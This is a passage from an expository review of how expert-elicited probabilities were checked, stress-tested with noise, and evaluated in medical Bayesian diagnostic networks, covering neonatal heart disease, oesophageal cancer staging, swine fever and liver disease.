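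For grunting in hypoplastic left heart, the 19 babies' scores averaged 0.233, of which only about 0.005 came from poor calibration. For the main problem in non-urgent heart disease, the expert probability was 100%, which implies an expected score of 0. Ten of the 21 babies scored 1, so the whole average of 0.48 came from poor calibration. On average, the actual score is higher than the expected score when an expert's probabilities are too extreme and lower when they are too cautious.

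The team used the split to see which estimates to ask for again. Persistent foetal circulation, in which a newborn's blood keeps bypassing the lungs, varies a great deal, and the cardiologists knew how much it varied. Answers about heart failure also varied widely, but the cardiologists knew the rates well. Answers about how the lungs looked on an X-ray varied too, but the cardiologists' estimates were poor.

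Overall, the probabilities were well calibrated. If an event is one possible answer to one question about one baby, the cardiologists gave 297 events a probability between 41 and 50%, for example, and 131 of them (44%) happened. Their judgements were somewhat too extreme, but Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest a possible reason other than overconfidence. The cardiologists were thinking of what they would find when they examined a baby at the specialist hospital, while the form recorded what a local doctor had said over the telephone. Telephone descriptions probably vary more, which would make accurate estimates of the hospital findings look too extreme. The team planned to check this against findings recorded at the hospital.

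### The events that could not happen

The clearest errors were among the events the cardiologists had given a probability of zero. Of these 3,210 events, 74 happened, and ten of the 74 came from the question about the main problem in non-urgent heart disease.

A single wrong zero can make a network rule out the correct disease, as Pathfinder had shown, so an error rate of 2.3%, which would be small for a forecaster, can be serious in a network. If each of the 74 events had happened to a different baby, the network would have ruled out the correct diagnosis for 37% of the 200. Some babies probably had several of these events, so the true share would be lower, but still far above 2.3%. The Brier score understates the problem because a wrong zero adds at most 1 to the total. The other common scoring rule uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the cardiologists' total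 would have become infinite after the first such event.

Clinicians had given some events a probability of zero, and about 2% of these happened, so Spiegelhalter and colleagues were inclined to treat every zero as a range of 0 to 4%.

### How a range becomes a number of patients

The ranges the cardiologists gave also let the team correct the cardiologists' estimates as new babies arrived. The method treats an expert's opinion as if it came from a number of imaginary patients, called the implicit sample, and then adds the real patients.

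To find that number, the team had to decide what a range meant. It assumed that the cardiologists thought there was about a 2 to 1 chance that the true figure was inside it. This is how sure a statistician would be about a range of one standard error on either side of an estimate, so the team could work backwards to the number of patients:

Implicit sample = middle × (1 − middle) / (half the width of the range)²

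For grunting in hypoplastic left heart, the estimated range of 30 to 40% has a midpoint of 0.35 and a half-width of 0.05, which gives 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.05², or 91. The range is therefore equivalent to 91 imaginary babies with the disease, 32 of whom grunted. If the next baby with the disease grunts, the count becomes 33 out of 92, and the probability rises from 35.2% to 35.9%. After the year's 19 real babies, seven of whom (37%) grunted, the count was 39 out of 110, or 35.5%. The probability hardly changed because the estimate was already close to the observed rate.

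A less precise estimate counts as fewer imaginary babies, so real cases change it more quickly. The cardiologists estimated that 5 to 15% of babies with a narrowed aortic valve would grunt. That range is as wide as the other one, but it counts as only 36 babies, because a ten-point range is less precise when the probability is low. After four real babies, none of whom grunted, the probability fell from 10% to 9%.

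How the team interpreted the ranges makes a big difference. Spiegelhalter and colleagues admit that the 2 to 1 chance was somewhat arbitrary, and one more question to the experts would have settled the matter. If the cardiologists had meant that they were 95% sure, the same range of 30 to 40% would carry as much weight as data on about 350 babies, and real cases would shift the estimate only about a quarter as far.

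When a question has more than two answers, the range for each answer implies a different sample size, and the team used the smallest. For the main problem in babies with a narrowed aortic valve, the range for heart failure implied a sample of 111 babies and the range for a murmur implied 69, so the team used 69.

| Main problem | Starting probability | Imaginary babies | Real babies | New probability |
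|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 95.4% | 65.8 | 2 | 92.9% |
| Murmur only | 4.6% | 3.2 | 1 | 5.8% |
| Cyanosis | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1.4% |
| Total | 100% | 69 | 4 | 100% |

The probability of cyanosis started at zero and rose after one baby had it, but only because the cardiologists had been unsure about the other answers. For non-urgent heart disease, every range they gave was 0–0% or 100–100%. Half the width of such a range is zero, so the formula divides by zero and the implicit sample is infinite. Ten of the 21 babies had a main problem that the cardiologists had rated impossible, but no number of such cases would change the probabilities.

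The team was trying large numbers in place of infinity, but these don't help much. If the certainty about the murmur counts as 1,000 imaginary babies, the 21 real ones lower the murmur's probability only to 99%. Treating each zero as a range of 0 to 4% works better. That range counts as 49 imaginary babies, about one for each of the four "impossible" problems and 45 for the murmur. After the 21 real babies, the probability of a murmur alone would be about 80%, and that of heart failure 8.5%. Both are still far from the 52% and 24% the team observed, but another year or two of babies would bring them closer.

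### Checking the oesophageal cancer numbers

Van der Gaag and colleagues could check 368 of the oncologists' 900 probabilities against old patient records they had kept for testing. For each one, they calculated the corresponding proportion of patients in the records, with a 95% confidence interval to allow for chance variation in small samples. The oncologists' figure was inside the interval for 250 of the 368 (68%).

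If all the oncologists' figures had been right, about 95% of them should have fallen inside the intervals calculated from the patient records, so perhaps a quarter or more were off by more than chance can explain. Falling inside was fairly easy, because the intervals were 25 percentage points wide on average. For patients who could swallow only liquids, the records gave a 50% chance of losing more than a tenth of their weight, based on 66 people, with an interval from 38 to 62%. For patients who couldn't swallow at all, the records gave 60%, based on only five people, and the interval ran from 17 to 100%, so almost any guess would have fallen inside it.

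The method could also be too strict. With the team's formula, the interval has zero width when the share in the records is 0 or 100%. If none of ten patients had a finding and the oncologists had said 2%, their answer would count as a miss, even though a 2% probability is consistent with seeing no cases in ten patients. The 68% could therefore be too high or too low. The records were also not fully independent of the experts, because the oncologists and their colleagues had cared for the patients. But the records were old, and the team thought the oncologists almost certainly could not recall the frequencies.

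The trends, such as "10% worse off", were less accurate. The records had enough patients to check 23 of the 65 trends, and 9 of them (39%) appeared in the data with the right direction and size. In four others, the data showed a similar trend that was weaker or went the opposite way. The starting figures matched the records better than the adjustments did, with 15 of the 23 close enough. Van der Gaag and colleagues thought most of the trends were based on too few patients to draw a firm conclusion. But a small sample usually makes it harder to show that two sets of figures differ, so 14 failures out of 23 is a poor result for a method that supplied more than a quarter of the network's numbers.

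### Abdominal pain in Leeds

The best-known evidence against asking clinicians for probabilities comes from a program for diagnosing sudden abdominal pain that the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues developed at the University of Leeds. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (2026) describes it as one of the first computer systems to help doctors make clinical decisions. A doctor filled in a form about the patient's history and examination, and the program used Bayes' rule and data from real patients' records to calculate the probabilities of seven common causes of the pain.

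Collecting patient records was slow, and several researchers of the time argued that doctors' own estimates would do instead. In 1972, Leaper, Horrocks, Staniland and de Dombal tested this by running the diagnostic program with each. In a 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, Hasman reports that the program did significantly worse with the clinicians' estimates, and that the Leeds team concluded it still needed large surveys of real patients. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks later found that, with survey data, the program diagnosed 91.5% of 552 patients correctly, compared with 81.2% for senior clinicians.

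The Leeds and London tests measured different things. Spiegelhalter and colleagues object that the Leeds team compared only the final diagnoses and did not identify the kinds of errors the clinicians had made. A few zeros can make a program much less accurate, even if all its other probabilities are good. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also suggest that the two subjects differ, since doctors have studied the presentation of heart defects in newborns far more carefully than that of abdominal pain.

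Another explanation is that clinicians meant different things by the same terms. The Leeds team found that clinicians interpreted some items quite differently when recording them, so it dropped those items and defined the rest precisely. The problem came back when other hospitals started to use the program. Hasman notes that differences in what a term means lead to different conditional probabilities and can make the program dangerous. If one clinician calls pain "severe" more readily than another, their probabilities for "severe pain" in appendicitis will differ even if both are correct. A survey avoids much of this problem if the doctors who record its patients use the same definitions as the doctors who later use the program.

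### One Dutch expert and 38 others

Most medical networks got their probabilities from one or two people, so it matters whether another expert would have given the same ones. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues tested this with vets in *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts*. Their network was meant to help vets across Europe recognise the early stages of classical swine fever, a very infectious pig disease. It had 32 variables, and one Dutch expert had supplied all of its more than 1,100 probabilities.

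Between December 2006 and May 2007, the team visited six other countries and asked 38 pig vets and researchers for some of the same probabilities. The experts answered on the same kind of scale as the oncologists. About 30 people answered each of the six questions below.

| Sign in the pig | Dutch expert | Average of the others | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear marks, early swine fever only | 29% | 58% | 15–95% |
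| Tear marks, swine fever and a gut infection | 29% | 56% | 15–85% |
| Tear marks, swine fever and a respiratory infection | 66% | 67% | 10–100% |
| Tear marks, swine fever and both infections | 66% | 72% | 20–100% |
| Snivelling, with an infected airway lining | 20% | 74% | 26–100% |
| Snivelling, without one | 1% | 30% | 5–96% |

The probabilities varied widely, and the Dutch expert's two figures for snivelling were lower than anyone else's. People agreed much more on the order. A pig with more infections should be more likely to have tear marks, and the team expected a respiratory infection to matter more than a gut infection. Of the 29 people who gave numbers for all four questions about tear marks, 18 (62%) put them in the expected order. Only one in 24 would do so by chance, and the questions weren't asked in that order. For snivelling, 28 out of 29 (97%) gave the higher figure to the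 pig with the infection, but this is less impressive because half would do so by chance and the answer is fairly obvious.

Van der Gaag and colleagues suggest that people start from a figure based on their own experience and then adjust it for the other questions. Their starting points differ a lot, but they mostly adjust in the right direction. The team recommends that experts first agree on the order of the related probabilities, then assess them in that order, starting from one reliable figure if possible.

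Agreement about order isn't enough to make a diagnosis, though. Snivelling is more likely in infected pigs according to both the Dutch expert's figures and the others' averages, but the expert's figures give a likelihood ratio of 20 for an infected airway lining, and the averages give about 2.5. If 1% of pigs have the infection, a snivelling pig has a 17% chance of having it with the first ratio and a 2.4% chance with the second.

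Some of the disagreement came from how the team asked its questions. In one country, the experts' average probability of tear marks with swine fever alone was 21%, compared with 56 to 75% in the other five. These experts said they found the questions hard because their country didn't have swine fever. But a native speaker who listened to a recording of the meeting thought the moderator had translated the questions badly, and that the experts may have given the probability of no tear marks. If so, their average for tear marks would be 79%, close to the 73% and 75% in two of the other countries.

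Unlike the others, the Dutch expert had worked on the network for more than two years and could ask about anything unclear. The team had also trained him to treat anything a question didn't mention as unknown, whereas the others may have assumed that the pig was healthy in every way the question left out. Pigs may also differ between countries because of their housing and feed. Nobody checked the probabilities against counts of real pigs, so the comparison can't show whether he or the other vets were closer to the truth.

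### What separated the good estimates from the bad

Experience alone doesn't explain which estimates were accurate. In the same year, Great Ormond Street received 20 babies with hypoplastic left heart and 21 with non-urgent heart disease, yet the cardiologists' estimates were right for one disease and badly wrong for the other.

It's more likely that the cardiologists were picturing different babies from the ones in the data. A cardiologist knows that a baby's heart disease isn't urgent only after the tests, when the baby has turned out to be fairly well. The local doctor on the telephone didn't know this and was worried enough to call. Babies with only a murmur may also have been less likely to be sent to London. Most babies with hypoplastic left heart are plainly very ill, so the local doctor and the cardiologist see much the same thing. This fits the Leeds experience with words, where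 an expert's answer could also be correct even though the data measured something slightly different.

The cardiologists, oncologists and vets estimated how often a finding occurs in patients with a disease. Clinicians' estimates of the probability of the disease itself tend to be less accurate. *Generating pre-test probabilities* concludes that earlier studies mostly found such estimates inaccurate. *Estimating disease likelihood*, a commentary on a large Australian study, reports that when clinicians read descriptions of a patient with possible angina and one with a possible stroke, only slightly more than half came within 20 percentage points of the correct figure. For a possible blood clot in a deep vein, fewer than one in ten did. Most of the errors were overestimates. The "correct" figure was an average over patients whose true risks varied, so some of the misses were less serious than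 they look, but 20 points is a generous margin. These clinicians probably did worse than the cardiologists, oncologists and vets partly because they weren't specialists. The rest of the difference may be because they had to combine the prior with the findings in their heads, whereas a network does this by arithmetic.

Doctors also differ in how often they learn that they were wrong. Hasman describes a study in which junior doctors in an emergency department were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses of broken bones but right in fewer than 60% of cases. In Leeds, clinicians got constant feedback during the trial of the abdominal pain program, and de Dombal and colleagues saw their performance improve markedly. The share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial closed in August 1972, the figure rose back towards its old level, so the improvement seems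 to have lasted only as long as the feedback did.

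## How much did wrong probabilities change the diagnosis?

Some of the clinicians' probabilities were badly wrong, but a wrong probability only does harm if it changes the diagnosis. In 1996, Henrion and colleagues deliberately distorted the probabilities in networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases and measured how much worse the diagnoses became.

### Adding noise to three liver networks

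The networks came from CPCS, a knowledge base for simulating patients that used the same kind of frequency weights as INTERNIST-1 and QMR. The team turned the weights into link probabilities and added leaks and priors. The full network had 365 variables, too many to compute with, so the team extracted three smaller networks with two, three and four diseases and 42, 146 and 245 variables, respectively.

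The team had too few real patients for a test this large, so it generated artificial ones from the full network, drawing the findings at random according to the network's probabilities. Most of these patients had at least one disease. The team revealed each patient's findings in five stages, from complaints the patient would volunteer, such as pain in the upper abdomen, to biopsy results.

The score was the average probability that a network gave to a disease in patients who had it and to its absence in patients who didn't. Without noise, the three-disease network averaged only 0.22 at the first stage. With all the findings, the three networks averaged 0.978.

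The team added random noise, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to the logarithm of each probability's odds. It used odds because an error of ten percentage points is much more serious for a probability of 10% than for one of 50%. At the lowest noise level, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by 10, which turns a probability of 80% into 98% or 29%. At the middle level the factor was 100, which turns 80% into 99.8% or 4%, and at the highest it was 1,000.

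The team added noise to the link, leak and prior probabilities separately. They made ten random noisy copies for each combination of three networks, three probability types and three noise levels, which gave 270 networks, or 273 with the originals. Testing them all on the artificial patients took 291,200 runs.

The diagnoses got worse as the noise increased, but much less than the team had expected. Noise in the links reduced performance the most overall. Noise in the leaks and priors had little effect until the highest level, where performance fell sharply. *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996), the full account of the project, also reports tests of very different conversions from frequency weights to probabilities, and again performance dropped only modestly. Reducing four levels of severity to "present" and "absent" made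 no significant difference.

### Missed diseases and false alarms

Errors in links and errors in leaks caused different mistakes. Without noise, the networks gave an average probability of 0.73 to diseases that were present and 0.97 to the absence of diseases that weren't. Noise in the links lowered the average for present diseases and had no detectable effect on the average for absent ones. Except at the highest level, noise in the leaks lowered the average for absent diseases and had no detectable effect on the average for present ones.

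Random errors in links weaken the evidence on average, so the network misses diseases. For example, suppose a finding has a leak of 0.05 and one disease causes it with a link of 0.8. The finding occurs in 81% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without, so its likelihood ratio is 16.2. If an error multiplies the odds of the link by 10, the ratio rises only to 19.5, because it can't go above 100% divided by 5%, or 20. If an error divides the odds by 10, the ratio falls to 6.4.

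The leak's effect has no such limit. Dividing its odds by 10 raises the likelihood ratio from 16 to 153, and multiplying them by 10 lowers it to 2.5. The increase is proportionally slightly larger than the decrease, so random errors in leaks make the evidence too strong on average, and the network diagnoses diseases that patients don't have.

### Why the diagnoses held up

One reason is that a patient usually has many findings, and together they push the probability of a disease close to 0 or 100%, where errors in the network's probabilities change it little. Suppose a disease has a prior of 1%, and each finding has a true likelihood ratio of 5, but the builder entered 3.

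| Independent findings | Right answer (ratio 5) | Network's answer (ratio 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 21% |
| 5 | 97% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 99.8% |

A large error in every finding makes no practical difference when there are ten findings, but with three it turns a probable disease into an improbable one. The table shows a bad case, because all the errors go in the same direction. In the experiment the errors were random, so a ratio that was too low for one finding could offset one that was too high for another.

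The other reason is that the team scored the system by the average probability it gave to the correct answer. Henrion and colleagues give the example of patients whose findings imply a 70% chance of a disease. A system that always gives 70% scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. A noisy system that gives 100% for a random half of these patients and 40% for the rest still averages 70%, and it also scores 0.58. On this measure, random errors cancel out if they leave the average probability unchanged.

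But they don't cancel out for the patients. When the noisy system says 100%, three patients in ten don't have the disease, and when it says 40%, seven in ten do. The Brier score shows the difference:

| System | Average probability given to the truth (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 70% | 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 |
| Says 100% or 40% at random | 0.56 | half of 0.30 + half of 0.30 = 0.30 |

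Henrion and colleagues' measure also rewards exaggerated probabilities, as adding up the unsquared gaps would, and they acknowledged that it could favour a noisy network over an accurate one. The experiment therefore shows that random errors did little harm to the average diagnosis, but it is weaker evidence of how often individual patients got a misleading answer.

### Limits of the experiment

The team tested only diagnosis, and thought that prediction might be more sensitive to errors. It also noted that nearly all the connections in its networks followed the noisy-OR rule or a version of it for several levels of severity, and that networks built on other rules might behave differently.

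The noise was also random, whereas human errors often go in the same direction. The team suggested testing noise that imitated the known biases in people's judgement. In the table of findings above, an expert who understates every likelihood ratio gives a patient with five findings a 71% chance of disease instead of 97%, and averaging over more patients of the same kind won't correct the error.

The team drew the patients from the network, so it knew exactly which diseases each one had. But this also made the original probabilities right by definition. The experiment measured how far the noisy networks strayed from the original, and couldn't show how well the original would diagnose real people.

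Henrion and colleagues concluded that identifying the right diseases, findings and connections was much more important than getting precise numbers. That may be true, but they had mostly varied the numbers. Their closest test of the network's structure was to include patients with diseases that the network left out, which lowered performance modestly. *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure* notes that network builders widely believe structure matters more than precise numbers, although researchers hadn't studied structural errors systematically.

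### Repeating the test with real patients

In *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, Kipersztok and Wang (2001) questioned both the score and the amount of noise. They argued that the results may hold only for small amounts of noise. At the levels used in 1996, most of the noisy probabilities fall near 0 or 100%, which is a poor model of an expert's imprecision. They proposed checking whether the most probable causes stay in the same order. In their preliminary tests on three networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems, some networks were more sensitive than previously believed.

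Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, ran the test on real patients. Their main network, Hepar II, covers 11 liver diseases with 70 variables and 2,139 probabilities, taken from the records of 699 patients at a Warsaw clinic. They first repeated the 1996 experiment, and the average probability of the correct disease rose as they added noise. This is probably because symmetric noise in the odds raises small probabilities on average. For example, multiplying the odds of a 1% prior by 10 gives 9.2%, and dividing them by 10 gives 0.1%, for an average of 4.6%. In individual patients, the noise changed which disease was most probable.

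So they measured accuracy instead, the share of patients for whom the network ranked the correct disease first. They used Hepar II and seven smaller networks that software had learned from public medical data. For each patient, they calculated the probabilities from all the other patients' data, added noise, and then diagnosed that patient.

Noise reduced accuracy in every network, but it had almost no effect while the typical error was below about 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. An error of 0.2 multiplies or divides the odds by 1.6, which turns 50% into 61% or 39%, and 10% into 15% or 6.5%. A careful expert might well stay within that range, but the 1996 experiment had started at a noise level five times as high. In Hepar II, noise in the probabilities for laboratory tests did the most harm, probably because those tests provide the most information about which disease the patient has.

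Onisko and Druzdzel also simulated experts who are consistently overconfident or underconfident. For overconfidence, they moved part of the smallest probability in each set to the largest. For underconfidence, they did the reverse. Overconfidence harmed the diagnosis least, random noise harmed it more, and underconfidence harmed it most.

This result is less reassuring about overconfident experts than it sounds. Accuracy depends only on which disease the network ranks first, so a network that gives the top disease a probability of 99.9% when the right figure is 70% loses no accuracy. The simulated experts also exaggerated probabilities that were correct to begin with, and the method of adding noise never gave a possible event a probability of zero, whereas the London cardiologists did so 74 times.

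### Rounding and zeros

An expert who rounds to the nearest 10% is imprecise but not biased, and this matters very little unless the rounding produces zeros. In *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, Onisko and Druzdzel rounded all of Hepar II's probabilities to coarser and coarser scales. They then repeated the rounding, but replaced every zero it had created with a tiny probability such as 0.1%.

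| Values allowed | Zeros in the network | Accuracy with zeros | Accuracy with tiny values instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1% | 116 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Every 10% | 400 | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| Every 20% | 605 | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0, 50% and 100% | 1,056 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 0 and 100% | 1,453 | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding to the nearest 10% halved the accuracy, almost entirely because small probabilities became zero. With tiny values in place of the zeros, the network kept about four fifths of its accuracy even when every probability was either almost 0 or almost 100%. Using 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% as the tiny value made little difference. The other three networks in the study gave similar results.

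This means the Dutch oncologists probably did little harm to the diagnosis by marking the scale to the nearest 5%. Their zeros were a much greater risk, and replacing a doubtful zero with 0.1% takes the expert no extra time.

### A limit on the damage from one number

These experiments changed many probabilities at once and counted the results. In *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2002; online copy 2011), Chan and Darwiche proved a limit on how much one wrong probability can change a conclusion in any network. If the probability is for a variable with two values, such as present and absent, an error that multiplies its odds by some factor can multiply or divide the odds of any conclusion by at most that factor.

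If the odds of one input are wrong by a factor of 2, a 90% diagnosis will stay between 82% and 95%, but a 50% diagnosis could fall anywhere from 33% to 67%. This helps explain the 1996 results, because many of the diagnoses were close to certain.

The same rule shows how accurate an input has to be. Suppose a builder wants to be sure that a conclusion won't move by more than 5 percentage points.

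| Current value of the input | Safe range if the conclusion is 90% | Safe range if the conclusion is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39–61% | 45–55% |
| 5% | 3.2–7.7% | 4.1–6.1% |

An input of 5% has a narrower safe range than one of 50%, because a small change in a small probability changes its odds by a large factor. A conclusion is therefore most sensitive to errors when the input is extreme and the conclusion itself is uncertain. Changing a small probability to zero changes the odds by an infinite factor, so the theorem puts no limit on the change in the conclusion. For instance, if a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a finding has a likelihood ratio of 999, a patient with the finding has a 50% chance of the disease. If the builder enters the prior as zero, a change of only a tenth of a percentage point, that chance drops from 50% to 0.

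Chan and Darwiche demonstrate the problem with a small network about a fire alarm. A fire or tampering can set off the alarm, people may then leave the building, and someone may report that they are leaving. Given such a report and no smoke, the network puts the probability of tampering at 50%. A builder who thinks it should be at least 65% can get there by raising the prior probability of tampering from 2% to 3.6%, or by lowering the chance of a false report from 1% to 0.47%. No change to any single probability for fire, smoke, the alarm or leaving would be enough.

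The limit applies to one wrong number, so several errors in the same direction can change the conclusion more. If ten inputs each have odds that are wrong by a factor of 2, the odds of the conclusion can be wrong by at most a factor of 1,024. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, Chan and Darwiche (2012) extended their methods to several probabilities at once. One of these methods finds the set of changes that corrects a conclusion while disturbing the rest of the network least.

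### Finding the numbers worth refining

Chan and Darwiche's limit holds for every network, so in a particular network the real effect is often smaller. A builder can calculate that effect exactly with a sensitivity function, which gives the conclusion for every possible value of one input.

The function has a simple form. The probability of a disease given some findings is the probability of having both the disease and the findings, divided by the probability of having the findings. If only one input changes, each of those two quantities changes along a straight line. So for an input x, the conclusion is always

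f(x) = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

where a, b, c and d depend on the rest of the network. Take the disease with a prior of 1% and a finding that occurs in 90% of people who have it. If x is the chance of the finding in people without the disease, the probability of disease in someone with the finding is 0.009 / (0.99x + 0.009).

| Chance of the finding without the disease | Probability of the disease |
|---|---|
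| 1% | 48% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 4% |

The curve is steep on the left and almost flat on the right, so an expert should think harder about whether a probability is 1% or 5%, but probably not about whether it is 10% or 20%. Coupé (2000) explains in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision-Theoretic Networks* that running the network with three values of the input is enough to work out the whole curve. When the network makes a prediction without any findings, the fraction's denominator equals 1 and the curve is a straight line.

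van der Gaag and Renooij (2013), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, the online copy of a 2001 conference paper, applied this to the oesophageal cancer network, which by then had 42 variables and 932 probabilities. With no patient data entered, only 206 of the probabilities had any effect on the cancer's stage. When they entered the data of 156 real patients one at a time, the number changed from patient to patient and went as high as 826. An input that doesn't matter for one patient may therefore matter a lot for the next.

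The slope of the curve shows how much a small change in an input moves a probability, but doctors usually want to know the most likely stage. So van der Gaag and Renooij also calculated how far each input could move before the most likely stage changed. These are four inputs, each for a different patient:

| Input | Value in the network | Slope for one of the stages | Value at which the most likely stage changes |
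|---|---|---|---|
| CT scan wrongly shows spread near the tumour | 2% | 2.07 | 17% |
| A polypoid tumour 5 to 10 cm long has reached the muscle layer but no further | 20% | 0.35 | 10% |
| CT scan wrongly shows growth into the space between the lungs | 5% | 1.34 | 4.8% |
| CT scan wrongly shows spread to the lungs | 5% | 0.71 | Never |

The input with the steepest slope would have to be wrong by 15 percentage points to change the stage, while the one with the gentlest slope would have to be wrong by only 10. For the patient in the third row, an error of 0.2 percentage points is enough, and van der Gaag and Renooij point out that it could lead to a different treatment. No expert could give a probability that precisely. But an error that small can change the stage only when two stages are almost equally likely, so the doctor mainly needs to know that the network can't distinguish between them.

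Van der Gaag and Renooij said that their results contradicted the 1996 claim that networks are highly insensitive to errors, and suggested that sensitivity varies between applications. They also asked a different question from Henrion and colleagues, who averaged over many patients, because they looked for the inputs that could change the result for a single patient.

A probability can have a large effect on the diagnosis and still be accurate. Coupé points out that a network of entirely accurate probabilities will often have as many influential ones as a network filled in at random. So the builder still needs the experts' ranges, as in the coma example, to decide which probabilities to ask about again.

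Coupé also compared versions of a whole network, about children with a hole between the two lower chambers of the heart, that differed in how much effort had gone into the probabilities. The network had 38 variables and 1,298 probabilities, of which 560 followed from definitions or from combinations that can't occur. A researcher with no medical training filled in the other 738 in seven hours, and a senior children's heart specialist filled them in separately in about 25 hours. A third version used evenly spread probabilities.

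The team then entered the findings of five typical patients. For two patients with signs of a large hole, the researcher's version and the specialist's agreed well on the chance that a large amount of blood was flowing through it. For a patient whose findings contradicted one another, these two versions differed widely, and the specialist thought his own fitted his judgement best.

The versions also gave different probabilities that the resistance of the blood vessels in the lungs was normal. The probability was low in the evenly spread version, high in the specialist's and in between in the researcher's. Within each version, it stayed much the same for all five patients, so the findings had little influence on it. Coupé traced the differences between versions to the priors, the probabilities entered at the start, which mostly determined the result where the findings had little influence.

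## How were the finished medical networks tested?

A network with accurate probabilities can still give wrong diagnoses if, for instance, its builder left out an important diagnostic test. It can also work well on one hospital's patients and badly on another's. Comparing single probabilities with patient counts, as the London and Dutch teams did, doesn't reveal either problem. Several teams therefore ran their whole network on cases with a known answer, but hardly any also tested it on patients from elsewhere.

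### Staging oesophageal cancer

The Dutch network predicted which of six stages, from I to IVB, a patient's cancer had reached. To test it, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Model for Staging of Oesophageal Carcinoma*, began with the records of 185 patients and excluded 29 that didn't give the stage. For each of the other 156, they entered the recorded symptoms and test results, 15 on average, and took the stage with the highest probability as the network's answer.

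The network's answer matched the recorded stage for 80 patients (51%). Answering "stage III" for everyone would have matched 44 (28%), so the network was useful but not accurate enough for a doctor to rely on.

The team then went through the records with the two oncologists, who agreed that the recorded stage was wrong in ten cases. For some other patients, surgeons had found a deeper tumour than the ultrasound had suggested, and the record combined the stage from after surgery with the findings from before it. Doctors had also often noted whether the cancer had spread to certain lymph nodes without noting which test had shown it, so the team had no test result to enter. For the nodes near one artery in the upper abdomen, the network's only test was a kind of keyhole surgery that had recently come into use. Most of these patients, treated between 1978 and 1985, had almost certainly never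 had it.

Van der Gaag and colleagues corrected the records, added two more tests for those nodes and one for nodes in the neck, and ran the network again. It now matched 132 patients, or 85%. The earlier account gives 134, because the team had entered the data slightly differently, and it breaks the results down by stage:

| Recorded stage | Matches in the first run | Matches in the second run |
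|---|---|---|
| I | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| IIA | 34 of 37 | 37 of 38 |
| IIB | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| III | 24 of 44 | 34 of 47 |
| IVA | 6 of 42 | 38 of 39 |
| IVB | 14 of 25 | 23 of 26 |
| All | 80 of 156 | 134 of 156 |

Stage IVA accounts for 32 of the 54 extra matches. A cancer's stage follows by definition from the tumour's depth and spread, so entering "the cancer has spread to these nodes" gives the network part of the answer. In this version, the team entered an average of 1.5 such facts per patient as certain and acknowledged that 86% "probably slightly overrates" the network. In the 2002 version, the team entered many of these facts as results of the new tests, which can be wrong, and only 0.4 per patient as certain. The score hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring.

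The bigger weakness is that the team used the same 156 patients to find what to fix and then to test the repaired network. The two accounts also differ on how the team chose which records to check. In the earlier one, the team examined the patients whose stage the network had got wrong. Checking only those records would raise the score, because wrong records that happened to agree with the network would go uncorrected. The 2002 paper says that the team checked every patient's record to avoid this bias. Even so, the oncologists who had supplied the probabilities decided which records were wrong, and the patients came from their own hospital. Setting aside half of the patients before the repair would have given a cleaner test.

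The second run still used the oncologists' first rough probabilities, which the team had not tuned to fit the patients. The 85% result is therefore decent evidence that quick elicitation can produce a usable network when the findings are entered properly. It is much weaker evidence of how the network would do at another hospital, where the records would have their own gaps.

### Near misses and confident mistakes

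Counting matches treats every wrong answer alike, whether the network was almost undecided or nearly certain. Van der Gaag and Renooij, in *Evaluation Scores for Probabilistic Networks*, therefore gave the network a Brier score. They didn't halve the sum of the squared gaps as the London team had, so a perfect answer scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. By then, the network matched 133 of the 156 patients. They give three of these patients as examples:

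| Patient | Recorded stage | Highest probabilities from the network | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IVA | IVA 82%, III 9% | Match | 0.04 |
| 2 | III | III 36%, IVA 35%, IVB 29% | Match | 0.61 |
| 3 | III | IIA 38%, III 37% | Miss | 0.56 |

The network assigned the correct stage a slightly higher probability for patient 3 than for patient 2, yet patient 3 counts as a failure and patient 2 as a success.

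The network's probabilities had an average score of 0.29 for all 156 patients, where lower is better. That was far below the 0.83 from giving each stage a one in six chance, and the 0.76 from using each stage's overall share in the records as its probability for every patient.

The averages that van der Gaag and Renooij give for each combination of stages imply an average score of about 0.18 for the 133 matches and about 0.94 for the 23 misses. A score of 0.94 is worse than the network would get by giving each of the six stages an equal probability, and roughly what it would get by giving 65% to the wrong stage and 30% to the right one. So the typical miss was not a near tie like patient 3's. In 19 of the 23 misses, the network predicted a less advanced stage than the recorded one, most often IIA instead of III, so a doctor who relied on it would sometimes underestimate the disease.

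Van der Gaag and Renooij didn't split the score into discrimination and calibration, so the 0.29 doesn't show how well calibrated the network is.

### QMR and its probabilistic version

The team that rebuilt QMR as a Bayesian network could compare the new version with the original program. In the second part of the study, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues used cases from *Scientific American Medicine*'s continuing education course for doctors. A specialist wrote each case and the editors checked it, so the correct answers didn't come from the people who had built the programs.

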